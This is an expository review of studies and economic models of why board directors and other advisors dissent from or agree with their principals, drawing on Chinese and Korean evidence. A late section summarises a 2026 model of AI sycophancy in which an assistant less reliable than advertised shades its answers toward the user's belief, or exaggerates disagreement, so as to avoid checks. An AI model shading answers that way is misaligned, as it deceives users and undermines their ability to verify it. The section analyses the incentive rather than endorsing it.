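The evidence for the first part of this explanation is thin. The raw difference in share prices could be due to chance. After adjusting for other factors, Du and colleagues report a gain of 1.5%, but only for companies that score zero on a four-point index of how entrenched the controlling shareholders are. Each point on the index reduces the gain by 0.8 percentage points, so at the average score of about 1.6, the gain is only about 0.2%.

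### Why the two studies disagree

In the table, the figure for directors who objected comes first in each pair.

| Outcome | Jiang and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seat at the company they opposed | Reappointed: 44.6% v 55.6% | Still on the board two years later: 38% v 46% |
| Seats they already held elsewhere | Lost: 0.40 v 0.42 seats | Kept: 57% v 48% |
| New seats | 0.148 more than colleagues within three years | 0.095 v 0.158 within two years |

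The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly in their findings on new seats. Both found that objectors were less likely to keep their seat at the company they had opposed, but neither found that they were more likely to lose seats they already held elsewhere. Du and colleagues found that objectors kept more of those other seats, though after adjustment this held only at companies where controlling shareholders were less entrenched.

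The findings may conflict because outsiders learn different things from a vote than from a written opinion. Unlike votes, opinions are not binding, and a joint opinion reveals little about any single director. But companies must disclose directors' views separately if they disagree, and Jiang and colleagues report that their main results held whether or not a negative opinion accompanied the vote. They do not say whether this check included the results on careers. There is little evidence, then, that the form of the objection explains the conflict.

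The choice of comparison group is a better explanation. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with colleagues on the same board. Du and colleagues' figures on new seats compare objectors with directors at any company who gave clean opinions, without adjusting for the company's condition. The companies that received modified opinions were in much worse shape:

- They lost an average of 2.4% on their assets, while the others earned 3.2%.
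- Auditors had raised reservations about the accounts of 21.6% of them, against 4.9% of the others.
- The chief executive or chairman left within two years at 54% of them, against 34% of the others.

Serving at a failing company may harm a director's prospects whether or not the director objected. Du and colleagues do not report how many new seats silent directors at the objectors' companies gained, but suppose, for illustration, that they gained only 0.05 each. The objectors, with 0.095, would then have gained nearly twice as many as the silent directors but 40% fewer than directors with clean opinions at other companies. In that case, the figures in both studies could be correct.

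In a closer comparison limited to companies that had received a modified opinion, objectors' odds of keeping their seat at the company they opposed were about 0.61 times those of the other directors. The result is significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that the companies' troubles do not fully explain why objectors lost those seats.

The apparent reward for dissent also depends on whether a study subtracts the seats a director loses from the seats the director gains. Jiang and colleagues report the two separately. By their figures, dissenting directors gain 0.148 new seats but lose an average of 0.11 of a seat through lower reappointment, and perhaps another 0.04 through early departure if the reappointment figures do not already include it. That leaves a director who still needs reappointment with a net gain of between zero and 0.04 of a seat. This figure is rough because it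 combines raw rates with an adjusted estimate, but it makes the reward look much smaller. Second-term directors have no reappointment to lose, so their net gain is larger, which fits the finding that they dissent more.

This cannot explain the whole conflict, because Du and colleagues also found that dissenters gained fewer new seats. However, they define that measure in one place as the number of seats gained and in another as the net gain. If they used the net gain, a director who lost one seat and found another would count as having gained none. Dissenters lose seats more often, so this would make their gains look smaller.

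Jiang and colleagues followed directors for three years, and Du and colleagues for two. A company can drop a director at the next election, while a new seat elsewhere depends on a vacancy, so a shorter follow-up might capture a larger share of lost seats than of new ones. Neither study reports new seats year by year, which is the data needed to test this.

Dissenters are probably somewhat better at finding new seats than silent colleagues from the same board, but worse than directors at healthier companies. The comparison with silent colleagues is the relevant one for a director deciding how to vote, who is already on that board. Dissenters' average gain over those colleagues is small, and the likely loss of their current seat offsets much of it.

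### Did dissent cause these changes?

Neither study assigned dissent at random, so their results may partly reflect differences between the people who dissent and those who don't. An able director might notice more bad proposals and also attract more offers from other companies. Jiang and colleagues adjust for education, press coverage and existing seats, but these are imperfect measures of ability, so their estimate of the career reward for dissent could be too high.

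Estimates of the career penalty for dissent could also be too high, because a director who has decided to leave has less reason to stay silent. This fits Khanna and Ma's finding that dissent clusters shortly before the director or the chairman leaves. Yang, in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, reports that directors frequently resign after dissenting on financial reporting. These departures may include directors who had already decided to leave when they objected, as well as directors who lost their seats as punishment.

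Khanna and Ma's results on careers are closer to Du and colleagues'. In their Chinese data, dissenters were significantly more likely to leave the market for directors altogether, which they estimate as a loss of more than 10% of annual income. The same doubt about timing applies. This result is also hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that dissenters kept their other seats as often as their fellow directors did. However, that finding covers only directors with several seats, and a director with one seat leaves the market by losing it.

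Du and colleagues tried to separate the effect of objecting from other differences between directors who object and those who don't. They predicted how likely each director was to object, using the size of the companies the director served and whether the director was a professor, and then compared the predictions with later changes in seats. The estimated effect of objecting grew to a loss of 1.3 seats, which is implausibly large for directors who held about 1.6. The method works only if company size and being a professor affect later seats only by changing how likely a director is to object. That is doubtful, because serving a large company makes a director more visible whether or not the director objects.

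### How other boards treat critics

Research in the United States suggests that punishment can come from other boards too. *Keeping Directors In Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) combined a survey of directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies with records of who had taken part in four kinds of reform that gave boards more control over managers. Directors who had taken part experienced more "social distancing", an informal social punishment, on the other boards where they served. The effect was stronger for directors of low or medium status.

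Directors who had recently experienced social distancing, directly or indirectly, were less likely to take part in such reforms again. A director can therefore keep every board seat and still learn not to challenge managers. Counting board seats, as the Chinese studies do, would not detect this punishment or its effect.

These results come from a time when American directors were more closely connected. Chu and Davis (2016) describe how shared directors linked nearly every major American company for most of the twentieth century, with a few especially well-connected people forming an "inner circle". In the 2000s, companies came to prefer less connected directors, and the inner circle disappeared. Social distancing may have weakened as a result, since news of a director's behaviour has fewer ways to travel between boards.

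Other American evidence is more favourable to directors who stand up to managers. Jiang and colleagues cite research that found better career opportunities for directors whose boards had given up takeover defences or dismissed underperforming chief executives. Du and colleagues describe work by Fich and Shivdasani, which found that independent directors of companies sued by shareholders over fraud generally kept their seats there but lost seats at other companies. Outsiders therefore punished weak monitoring that the directors' own company tolerated, which is roughly the reverse of what happens to a dissenter.

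Investors and regulators may value a director who objects, but the insiders who influence nominations at other companies may fear that the director will object there too. Insiders at the director's current company know whose proposal the director opposed and can soon decline to renew the seat. An advisor in this position can be fairly sure that the current principal will penalize dissent, but not that anyone else will reward it.

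### Leaving instead of dissenting

A director who sees trouble can also resign. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) compared 52 public resignations by outside directors of American companies between 1990 and 2003 with 52 quiet departures. About half of the directors who resigned publicly said they were too busy. The rest criticised the company or cited another problem that probably reflected conflict with its managers.

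The directors who left quietly were mostly retirees in their mid-sixties, while those who announced their resignations were typically working professionals in their mid-fifties. Dewally and Peck conclude that the younger directors had more reason to protect their reputations. The critics were more likely to work in finance and to have sat on the audit or pay committee, so a scandal would have embarrassed them more. They tended to leave companies with weak boards, falling performance and signs that managers were inflating profits. The study helps explain why directors speak out, but it does not cover their later careers, so it cannot show whether speaking out helped them.

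Public records probably understate how often directors leave over a dispute. Since 2004, American companies have had to disclose within four days if a director resigns because of a disagreement. *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) studied disputes involving directors. According to Dewally and Peck, an earlier version of that study covered 168 resignations from 1995 to 2006, more than 42% of them from the last two years. Many earlier disputes may have ended in departures that looked routine.

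Quiet departures can still be a sign of trouble. *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz) found that after an outside director left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their earnings or face a securities fraud lawsuit. Directors may have seen the trouble coming, or their departure may have weakened the board. A director who leaves early and says nothing avoids a fight with the insiders and some of the later blame, but shareholders get no warning and lose the director best placed to give one.

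## Which changes of rules have made directors dissent more?

The clearest rise in dissent came from a Chinese pilot scheme in 2016, which made it more likely that someone would ask directors why they had approved a proposal. A 2020 law that greatly raised the penalties for directors led many to resign, but the evidence that it increased dissent is weaker. Such changes are useful tests of incentives because governments imposed them on many companies at once, whatever the directors wanted.

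### A shareholder with 100 shares

In December 2014 China set up the Securities Investor Service Center, a non-profit owned by several exchanges and supervised by the securities regulator. In February 2016 the regulator announced that the centre would buy 100 shares, the smallest amount anyone can trade, in each listed company incorporated in Shanghai, Hunan or Guangdong (except Shenzhen). These holdings carried almost no voting weight, but they gave the centre a shareholder's legal rights, including the right to attend shareholder meetings, inspect board minutes and sue.

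The centre used these rights to question independent directors' conduct. At one company's annual meeting, it asked about the close similarity between the independent directors' self-evaluations. At ST Huiqiu, it publicly questioned whether named independent directors had neglected their duties, and the regulator then opened an investigation. In about a third of the important interventions it published between 2016 and 2019, it asked independent directors why they had voted yes or how they had concluded that a deal was fair to small shareholders.

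Cao, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, measured the effect on votes using difference-in-differences. They took the change at the pilot companies after the scheme began and subtracted the change at similar companies outside it, so that they would not credit the scheme with other changes in 2016 or with differences that already existed between the two groups. The comparison companies came from neighbouring areas with similar economies: Jiangsu for Shanghai, Hubei for Hunan, and Shenzhen for the rest of Guangdong.

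The table shows how many companies each year had at least one dissenting vote by an independent director. The 2016 figures are calculated from the averages and final estimate that Cao and colleagues report.

| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 pilot companies | 4 (0.9%) | 18 (4.0%) | +3.1 points |
| 503 comparison companies | 9 (1.8%) | 4 (0.8%) | −1.0 point |

The estimated effect is therefore 4.1 percentage points, about twice the average rate of 1.8% across both groups and years. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed alike without the scheme. The gap between them was stable from 2013 to 2015, which supports this assumption.

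But the result depends on few companies. About a quarter of the effect comes from the fall in the comparison group, which the scheme does not obviously explain. The scheme also covered whole regions, so another event in Shanghai in 2016, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of the centre's shareholding. A longer test was impossible because in April 2017 the regulator began extending the scheme to all listed companies, which left no comparison group.

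More dissent is an improvement only if directors object to the right proposals, and some of the other results suggest that they did. Share-price reactions to pilot companies' acquisition announcements improved by 3.7 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. A measure of the money that controlling owners had taken out of the companies as loans fell by 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 1.6% of company assets. Loan guarantees for controlling owners did not fall significantly, perhaps because regulators were already watching them closely.

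These results suggest that directors did not start objecting to everything. They do not prove that the directors' objections caused the improvement, because the centre also pressured managers directly. About 45% of its published interventions concerned acquisitions and reorganisations.

The centre's questioning also seems to have harmed directors' careers. Cao and colleagues followed 449 independent directors whom the centre questioned between 2016 and 2019. Compared with directors the centre never questioned, they lost about 36.5% of their board seats, and the loss appeared only after the questioning. A director at a pilot company could therefore lose seats by agreeing as well as by dissenting.

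This comparison has a similar weakness to Du and colleagues' study of written opinions. The centre chose troubled or controversial companies, so the directors it questioned might have lost seats anyway. The losses also came too late for directors to have observed them in 2016, so if fear of losing seats explains that year's rise in dissent, directors must have anticipated the danger.

### Heavier penalties and the Kangmei judgment

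Beneish and colleagues argue that the 17-fold rise in penalties under China's 2020 Securities Law changes whether a board seat is worth having. If a seat pays 100,000 yuan and the penalty is 200,000, a director who cares only about money should keep the seat unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 50%. With a penalty of 3.4 million yuan, that threshold falls to about 3%.

In November 2021 a court ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had overstated its cash by up to 88.7 billion yuan, to pay about 2.46 billion yuan to 52,037 investors. The court also made five independent directors each liable for 5% or 10% of that sum. Fortune (2021) put their liability at between 123 million and 246 million yuan each. Kangmei had paid them less than 200,000 yuan a year, so even the smaller amount equals more than 600 years of fees. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* reports that Kangmei's reorganisation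 repaid all its creditors in full, so the directors may have paid far less than these maximums.

Many independent directors at other companies resigned after the judgment. Liao (2021), in *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find*, reported that companies struggled to replace them because candidates thought the risk outweighed the pay. The far smaller Zhengzhou Baiwen fine, the regulator's first on an independent director, had a similar effect two decades earlier. More than ten independent directors resigned within about a year, according to SCMP's *Independent directors quit as CSRC gets tough*.

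The 2020 law allows a more careful comparison, because it covers companies listed in mainland China but not those listed only in Hong Kong. Lin (2024), in *Do minority shareholder protection laws benefit investors?*, compared 86 companies listed in both places with similar companies listed only in Hong Kong. In 2020, early departures of independent directors rose by about 0.48 more per company at the companies listed in both places than at those listed only in Hong Kong.

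However, departures had been falling at the companies listed in both places and rising slightly at the others. Lin argues that these opposite trends make the sudden reversal more striking. That is reasonable, but they also make the estimate of the effect's exact size unreliable. The study covers only one year under the new law and does not examine votes.

Yang reports that resignations rose most at companies that were more likely to misreport, and among directors with more reputation to protect. Beneish and colleagues also found more resignations where directors were paid less. Directors who resigned had often dissented first, mainly because they could not establish whether the company's financial reports were reliable.

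This sequence suggests that directors often use dissent and resignation together. It does not show that the law increased dissent overall, because some directors may already have decided to leave when they objected.

Ding and colleagues' study of directors whose former colleague was penalised gives better evidence that fear of punishment increases dissent. Its estimates range from a doubling of the dissent rate to nearly a tripling. But the penalties those directors saw were mostly small by the standards of 2020, and a penalty large enough to ruin a director might have a different effect.

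### Who replaced the directors who left

Well-known directors were more likely to dissent in Jiang and colleagues' data. If the directors with the most to lose are the first to resign, heavier penalties may remove likely dissenters from the companies that most need them. Yang reports that the directors who replaced those who left after the 2020 law had characteristics consistent with weaker monitoring.

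Lin found that the replacements differed little from the people who had left. At companies listed in both places, the replacements were two years younger on average, and about the same share were women. The two findings are compatible, because age and sex are weak predictors of how well someone monitors managers. The companies seem to have been filling sudden vacancies rather than redesigning their boards.

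Masulis, Shen and Zou (2024) studied a 1999 US court ruling that made securities class actions much harder to bring in part of the country. The quality of newly recruited independent directors improved after the ruling, but only among candidates who had not previously faced the risk of such lawsuits. Lower liability may therefore attract better directors while giving each of them less reason to object. The study concerns recruitment and does not show which effect matters more for dissent.

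Resignations gave shareholders some information. Share prices fell when directors resigned, and they fell further at companies with a higher risk of misreporting. But a resignation gives investors less information than a dissenting vote with a published reason, and it leaves a vacancy that the insiders can help fill.

### What publishing votes can and cannot explain

The effect of China's 2004 disclosure rule on dissent is unknown. Companies did not publish individual directors' votes before the rule, so researchers have no earlier dissent rate to compare with. The rule also applied to all listed companies, which leaves no comparison group like the one in the 2016 pilot.

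Publication could raise or lower recorded dissent. It lets a director earn a reputation for independence, which should encourage dissent. But it also gives managers more reason to settle disagreements before the vote, as Khanna and Ma suggest, which would lower recorded dissent.

Publishing directors' votes has not by itself made dissent common. South Korea has required listed companies to disclose each outside director's votes since 2003. Kim, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Outside Director Tenure Limit*, examined 87,464 of these votes, cast from 2018 onwards, and found that only 0.13% opposed the proposal. Including abstentions, the figure was 0.18%, not far above the Chinese rate of 0.12%.

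Disclosure makes other incentives possible, because investors and other boards can react to a vote only if they learn about it. The investor centre could also more easily ask directors to justify their approvals when it could find out how they had voted. The effect of the 2016 pilot may therefore depend partly on disclosure, even though disclosure cannot explain the difference between the pilot and comparison companies.

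### Protecting directors who object

Chinese law protects directors who vote against a harmful proposal, but this protection matters little if they are unlikely to be penalized anyway. Cao and colleagues argue that this was long the case, because investors could rarely sue directors.

In the table's invented example, a seat pays 100,000 yuan. Opposing a proposal would lower the director's expected future pay by 20,000 yuan, because the insiders might not reappoint them. There is a 5% chance that regulators will later punish the directors who approved the proposal. Each figure in the table is the amount in yuan that the director can expect to have left.

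| The director's choice | Penalty of 200,000 | Penalty of 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 90,000 | −70,000 |
| Dissent, with full protection | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Dissent, with the expected penalty halved | 75,000 | −5,000 |
| Resign before the vote | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty is small, the director does best by agreeing, even if the law fully protects dissenters. When it is large, a director with full protection does best by staying and objecting, while one with only partial protection does best by resigning. In practice, protection has probably been partial, since Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissenters' odds of a penalty were a little over half those of other directors.

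In this example, the director dissents only when heavy penalties are combined with strong protection. Neither reduces the 20,000 yuan that the director loses by annoying the insiders, because the law can exempt a dissenter from a fine but does not require anyone to renominate that director.

After the resignations, Chinese authorities also began to protect some directors who had not objected. A 2022 rule can exempt directors from liability for missing a problem outside their professional field if they took due care and sought expert help. This is fairer to part-time directors, whom the Kangmei court had judged by much the same standard as executives. According to Yang, three times as many companies also had directors' liability insurance after the 2020 law, although premiums had risen sharply. Directors who are protected however they vote have less reason to resign, but also less reason to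 dissent.

A fine matters only if a company's wrongdoing comes to light, which may take years. The investor centre could ask directors for their reasons soon after a vote, and it could inspect the minutes to check how they had reached their decision. Directors who had approved a proposal without reading the papers would not have had an answer ready, so the questioning may encourage directors to study proposals as well as to oppose them.

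The share of pilot companies with any dissent in a year rose more than fourfold, while having a former colleague penalised raised a director's dissent rate nearly threefold at most. These figures do not establish that questioning works better than punishment, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a rate for individual directors. There is no comparable estimate for legal protection, which covered directors everywhere in China. The pilot ran alongside that protection and the existing penalties, so its result does not show what questioning would achieve alone.

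### Limiting how long directors can serve

Another approach is to take away the prospect of reappointment. In January 2020 South Korea barred companies from re-electing outside directors who had served more than six years at one company or nine years within one business group. The rule affected 803 of the 3,669 outside directors at the companies that Kim and colleagues examined. Only 386 of them left at the first annual meetings under the rule, mostly because the others' terms had not ended. Some companies kept their long-serving directors for another year by lengthening terms from two years to three.

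In 2018 and 2019, the long-serving directors voted against 0.07% of proposals, while other outside directors at the same companies voted against 0.15%. The directors elected in 2020 voted against 0.18% in their first two years. Removing long-serving directors therefore seems to have made boards slightly more critical.

The evidence is limited because every company in the vote comparison was subject to the rule. The new directors' dissent rate also rests on only about 14 votes against, out of nearly 8,000. Dissent also rose sharply in 2021 among first-term directors, who could still hope for a second term, so something other than the rule may have contributed.

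Kim and colleagues also checked whether the rule changed the behaviour of directors in their second term, who could no longer seek a third. These directors dissented more often in 2021, but the increase was not significantly larger than among first-term directors, possibly because second-term directors could still hope for a seat at another company in the same group. Any effect of the rule probably came mainly from replacing directors.

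More recent reforms are harder to assess. China's 2023 rules tightened the requirements for independent directors and focused their work on conflicts of interest between a company and its insiders. *Independent Directors and Firm Value* (Jiao, Sun and Lu, 2024) finds that share prices fell at companies that did not meet the new criteria, and attributes part of the fall to the cost of finding qualified directors. The study covers share prices, so it does not show whether directors began to vote differently.

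In 2025 South Korea amended its Commercial Act so that directors owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company. The Fair Trade Commission's survey of board votes ended in May 2025, before the amendment. The newspaper review of June 2026 came after it, but the amendment applied to every company reviewed, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

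## Why would an advisor who knows better agree with a principal who is wrong?

An advisor who knows better may still agree because of how the principal, or a future employer, judges advice. Economists have modelled several versions of this problem. In the simplest, the principal can judge the advice only against their own opinion.

### Judging advice by the principal's own opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analysed firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgement. Firms do this to motivate effort, but it also gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

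Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number but can do so only roughly. A worker can estimate it better, and more accurately with more effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This works as long as the worker doesn't know what the boss thinks, because both estimates tend to lie near the truth, so a more careful worker will usually come closer to the boss's. But a worker who can find out the boss's opinion can earn the reward more easily by repeating it.

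Suppose the number is the cost of a factory. The worker's study puts it at 100 million yuan, with a typical error of 10 million. The boss has a private guess with a typical error of about 17 million. A chance remark suggests to the worker that this guess is 60 million, and such hints are typically wrong by 10 million. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody knows anything else about the cost, then:

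- The best estimate of the cost is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 million.
- The best prediction of the boss's guess is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 million.

A worker whose pay depends on accuracy reports 92 million, and one whose pay depends on matching the boss reports 68 million. The boss cannot easily undo the distortion, because a report of 68 million could mean that the study gave 100 million and the hint was 60 million, or that both were 68 million.

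Prendergast concludes that firms face a trade-off between effort and honesty, and may do best to avoid incentive pay. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to exert effort and to report truthfully. Incentive pay therefore doesn't have to produce conformity, though simply rewarding agreement is still likely to.

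Overcoming Bias also objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the worker has reported, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One proposed explanation is that these bosses have bosses of their own, who take disagreement from subordinates as a sign of incompetence. People who consult a chatbot often reveal their opinion too, though probably just because it is natural to mention it when asking. They could avoid some of the problem by asking for the chatbot's view before giving their own.

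### Why a correct yes-or-no call can hide the evidence

Evidence can also be lost when the principal eventually learns the truth. Suppose a principal is 80% sure that a new shop will succeed, and past experience justifies that confidence. An advisor has separate evidence that points to the correct outcome 70% of the time. The table shows what happens in 100 such cases.

| | Shop would succeed | Shop would fail | Chance of success |
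|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to success | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| Evidence points to failure | 24 | 14 | 63% |

When the evidence points to failure, success is still more likely, with a 63% chance (24 / 38). An advisor whose pay depends on a correct yes-or-no call therefore says "success" in all 100 cases and is right in 80. An advisor who always reported what the evidence pointed to would be right in only 70. Agreeing is the honest answer to the question the principal asked, but the principal never learns that the chance of success has fallen from 80% to 63%.

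This matters if a failed shop loses three times as much as a successful one earns. The principal should then open a shop only if its chance of success is above 75%. Opening all 100 shops earns 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 times the profit of one successful shop. Opening only the 62 with favourable evidence earns 56 − 3 × 6 = 38 times, nearly twice as much.

The principal can recover the evidence by asking for a probability and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. This is a rule that gives the advisor the best expected score for stating the probability they really believe. One such rule is the squared penalty, also called the Brier score:

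penalty = (r − x)²

Here r is the stated chance of success, and x is 1 if the shop succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the advisor believes that the chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the advisor says, and the term before it is smallest when r equals p. So an advisor who believes the probability is 63% should say 63%.

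Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. The table compares the squared penalty with the plain distance between r and x for an advisor whose belief is 63%.

| Stated chance of success | Expected squared penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 63% | 0.233 | 0.465 |
| 80% | 0.261 | 0.421 |
| 100% | 0.368 | 0.368 |

With the distance penalty, the advisor does best by claiming to be certain of success. This brings back the yes-or-no problem even though the principal asked for a probability.

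The squared penalty also gives the advisor a reason to look at the evidence. Looking lowers its expected penalty from 0.160, which it gets by repeating 80%, to 0.143. The yes-or-no advisor gains nothing by looking, because it would make the same call whatever the evidence showed.

But the incentive for honesty is weak. The advisor loses only 0.028 under the scoring rule by repeating the principal's 80% instead of saying 63%. If the principal also rewards agreement, even slightly, that reward could outweigh the loss.

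### Looking well informed

Most advisors have a reputation to protect but no scoring rule. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants to appear well informed, such as a company director hoping for reappointment. The expert sees some evidence and makes a report. An evaluator later learns the truth and uses it with the report to judge the expert's ability.

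In the simplest case, with two possible outcomes and two possible signals, an expert reports honestly only if the principal is unsure enough. If the expert's evidence is right 70% of the time, for example, the principal's initial belief in an outcome must lie between 30% and 70%. If the principal is 80% sure of an outcome, the expert is more likely to be right by always naming that outcome. A principal who understands this learns nothing from the report.

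When evidence can vary in strength, complete honesty is almost never possible. Experts who do not know how able they are tend to shade their reports toward what everyone expected, because an extreme report looks like the product of poor information. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) concludes that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. In the shop example, the decision whether to open depends on the strength.

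The distortion does not help experts on average if their benefit rises in proportion to their reputation. A rational evaluator allows for it, so an expert's expected reputation is the same whether or not experts in general are honest. Hiring several experts does not remove the distortion if each faces the same incentives and has independent evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that suitable payments could restore honesty, as the scoring rule does in the example above.

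Laboratory results support part of this theory. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, had participants report to evaluators who later checked the reports against the truth. The participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts.

The economist Andrea Prat finds that observing an expert's action, rather than its consequences, can harm the principal by encouraging the expert to conform. Publishing directors' votes reveals their actions immediately, while the consequences may take years to appear. This is another reason disclosure alone might not increase dissent.

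### Looking unbiased

An advisor may also worry about seeming to have an agenda. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the honest advisor wants exactly what the principal wants, but the principal suspects the advisor might be biased in a known direction. The advisor cares about this suspicion only because it makes the principal discount the advisor's future advice.

Suppose a chairman thinks there is a 50% chance that a new director is honest and a 50% chance that the director is hostile and will object to everything. Good and bad deals are equally common, and the director's evidence is right 75% of the time. If honest directors always report what they see, Morris's formulas give these results:

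| What the director does | Chairman's belief that the director is honest |
|---|---|
| Before the vote | 50% |
| Approves | 100% |
| Objects, and the deal proves bad | 43% |
| Objects, and the deal proves good | 20% |

The objection damages the director's reputation even when it proves right. A hostile director would object to every bad deal, but an honest one objects to only 75% of them, so a correct objection is still some evidence that the director is hostile.

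If future decisions matter enough, honest directors start to approve deals they think are bad. The chairman then learns less from approval, and an objection looks even more hostile. In the extreme case, advice carries no information. Morris shows that this is certain only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones, which limits the harm.

Concern for reputation can also make a biased advisor give less biased advice and help the principal learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

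The theory does not always predict agreement. If shareholders suspect that a director is too close to the managers, an honest director has a reason to object to sound proposals. The result also depends on the advisor being unable to prove what it knows. A director who can show the board an auditor's letter, or a chatbot that can show its calculations, gives the principal something to check besides the advisor's motives.

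### Directors with two audiences

Whether directors gain more by pleasing managers or shareholders depends on who chooses directors at other companies. In *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, Levit and Malenko (2014) model two companies whose directors vote on whether to shift control from managers to shareholders. Outsiders see who ends up in control but not how each director voted. One of the companies may then lose a director, and whoever controls it picks the replacement. Managers and shareholders each want a director who is friendly to them.

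A director votes for shareholder control if their personal preference for it is greater than

α × (δ / K) × (1 − 2τ)

Here α is the value of another board seat, δ is the chance that the other company has a vacancy, K is the number of directors on each board, and τ is the chance that shareholders control the other company.

Suppose α is 50, δ is 20% and K is nine. If τ is 20%, the threshold is 0.67, so directors who only mildly favour shareholder control vote against it. If τ is 80%, the threshold is −0.67, so even directors who mildly favour the managers vote for shareholder control. The same directors would vote differently because a different group controls the next appointment.

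These votes also determine whether managers or shareholders control the next appointments. Whichever side most directors support stays in control and keeps rewarding directors who are loyal to it. Levit and Malenko find that control by either side can sustain itself when board seats are valuable enough, so two otherwise similar countries could end up with very different boards.

Making reputation matter more to directors therefore reinforces the existing balance of power between shareholders and managers. Levit and Malenko argue that more transparency, or allowing directors to hold more board seats, is likely to help where shareholders are strong and to make matters worse where managers are. But where shareholders are strong, directors may shift control to them just to look independent, even when the managers' expertise makes it better to leave control with the managers.

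A later cross-country study with the same main title, *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (2015), supports the main prediction. It finds that a shareholder-friendly reputation helps directors gain board seats in countries with strong governance and hurts them where governance is weak. Differences in governance between countries cannot explain why the two studies of Chinese directors' careers disagree, since both cover the same country in overlapping years.

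### Checking only the answers that surprise

An AI advisor could have a reason to agree even if nobody rewards agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a company that advertises how reliable its assistant is, for example on mathematics questions. A user who asks about something else doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on that topic. The company wants the user to believe that the assistant is, and chooses in advance how the assistant will turn its estimates into answers. The user knows this policy, sees an answer and may check it against the truth.

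A reliable assistant gives more weight to its evidence and less to the user's belief, so its answers tend to be further from that belief. Answers that differ sharply from the user's belief therefore look competent, and a company whose assistant is less reliable than advertised gains by making it exaggerate its disagreement with the user rather than agree.

Suppose a user expects a shop to have 100 customers a day, and the assistant's raw evidence points to 200. The assistant's reliability on this topic is 0.3, so an honest answer is 130, which is 30% of the way from the user's belief to the evidence. The company advertises a reliability of 0.97. The table applies Cheng and Reshidi's results to this case. Its last row assumes that the user's belief has a standard deviation of 50 customers.

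| How often the user checks | Best answer for the company |
|---|---|
| Never | 154 |
| A quarter of all answers | 136 |
| Every answer | 132 |
| Almost never for expected answers, rising to a quarter for surprising ones | Between 100 and 130 |

More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The assistant shades its answers toward the user's belief only when the user checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose a less reliable assistant even when it is honest, because its estimates are typically further from the truth. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to the user's belief, where checks are rare. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, which uses the same reliabilities and the checking pattern in the last row, the assistant shades about 85% of its estimates toward the user's belief and exaggerates the rest.

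The more reliable a company claims its assistant is, the more it loses from a check, and the more reason it has to avoid one. If the assistant's real reliability is 0.3 and the company advertises 0.97, checking an honest answer reduces the logarithm of the user's odds that the assistant is as good as advertised by 9.6 on average. That is equivalent to dividing the odds by about 15,000. If the company advertises only 0.6, the average fall is about 0.1, equivalent to dividing the odds by 1.1. The sycophancy disappears as the assistant's real reliability approaches the advertised level.

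In this setting, a surprising answer is more likely than an expected one to come from a reliable assistant, so a user who only wants an accurate number should check it less. Checking surprising answers more makes sense if mistakes harm the user more when they depart from their original plan. For instance, an employee might get the blame for an error only after changing an established policy.

Chinese boards have had a similar imbalance, because directors usually have to explain a dissenting vote but not an approval. Dissent rose after the investor centre began questioning approvals. This fits the idea that directors are more likely to agree when only disagreement is scrutinised, although the centre also increased scrutiny overall.

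Cheng and Reshidi conclude that removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove this incentive. That follows from their assumptions, but they do not test whether companies behave this way. The theory also requires users to know the company's reporting policy, which few real users do.

### When an organisation gains from people who disagree

Disagreement can be useful even when the person who disagrees has no information. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an informed decision maker who chooses a project and an implementer who carries it out. "Dissent" here means that the two prefer different projects, not that anyone objects aloud. This difference makes the decision maker rely more on objective information and makes their choices more credible, but the implementer may be less motivated.

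An invented example shows the trade-off. With full effort, a project has a 60% chance of success if the evidence favours it and 50% if not. The evidence is equally likely to favour project A or project B. The manager personally values a success with A 25% more than a success with B.

If the implementer also likes A, the manager always chooses A. Even when the evidence favours B, A is worth 0.50 × 1.25 = 0.625 to the manager, compared with 0.60 for B. The average success rate is 55%.

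Now suppose the implementer prefers B and works less hard on A, which cuts A's chance of success by a tenth. When the evidence favours B, A is worth only 0.45 × 1.25 = 0.56 to the manager, so the manager chooses B. When the evidence favours A, the manager still chooses A, which now succeeds 54% of the time. The average success rate rises to 57%.

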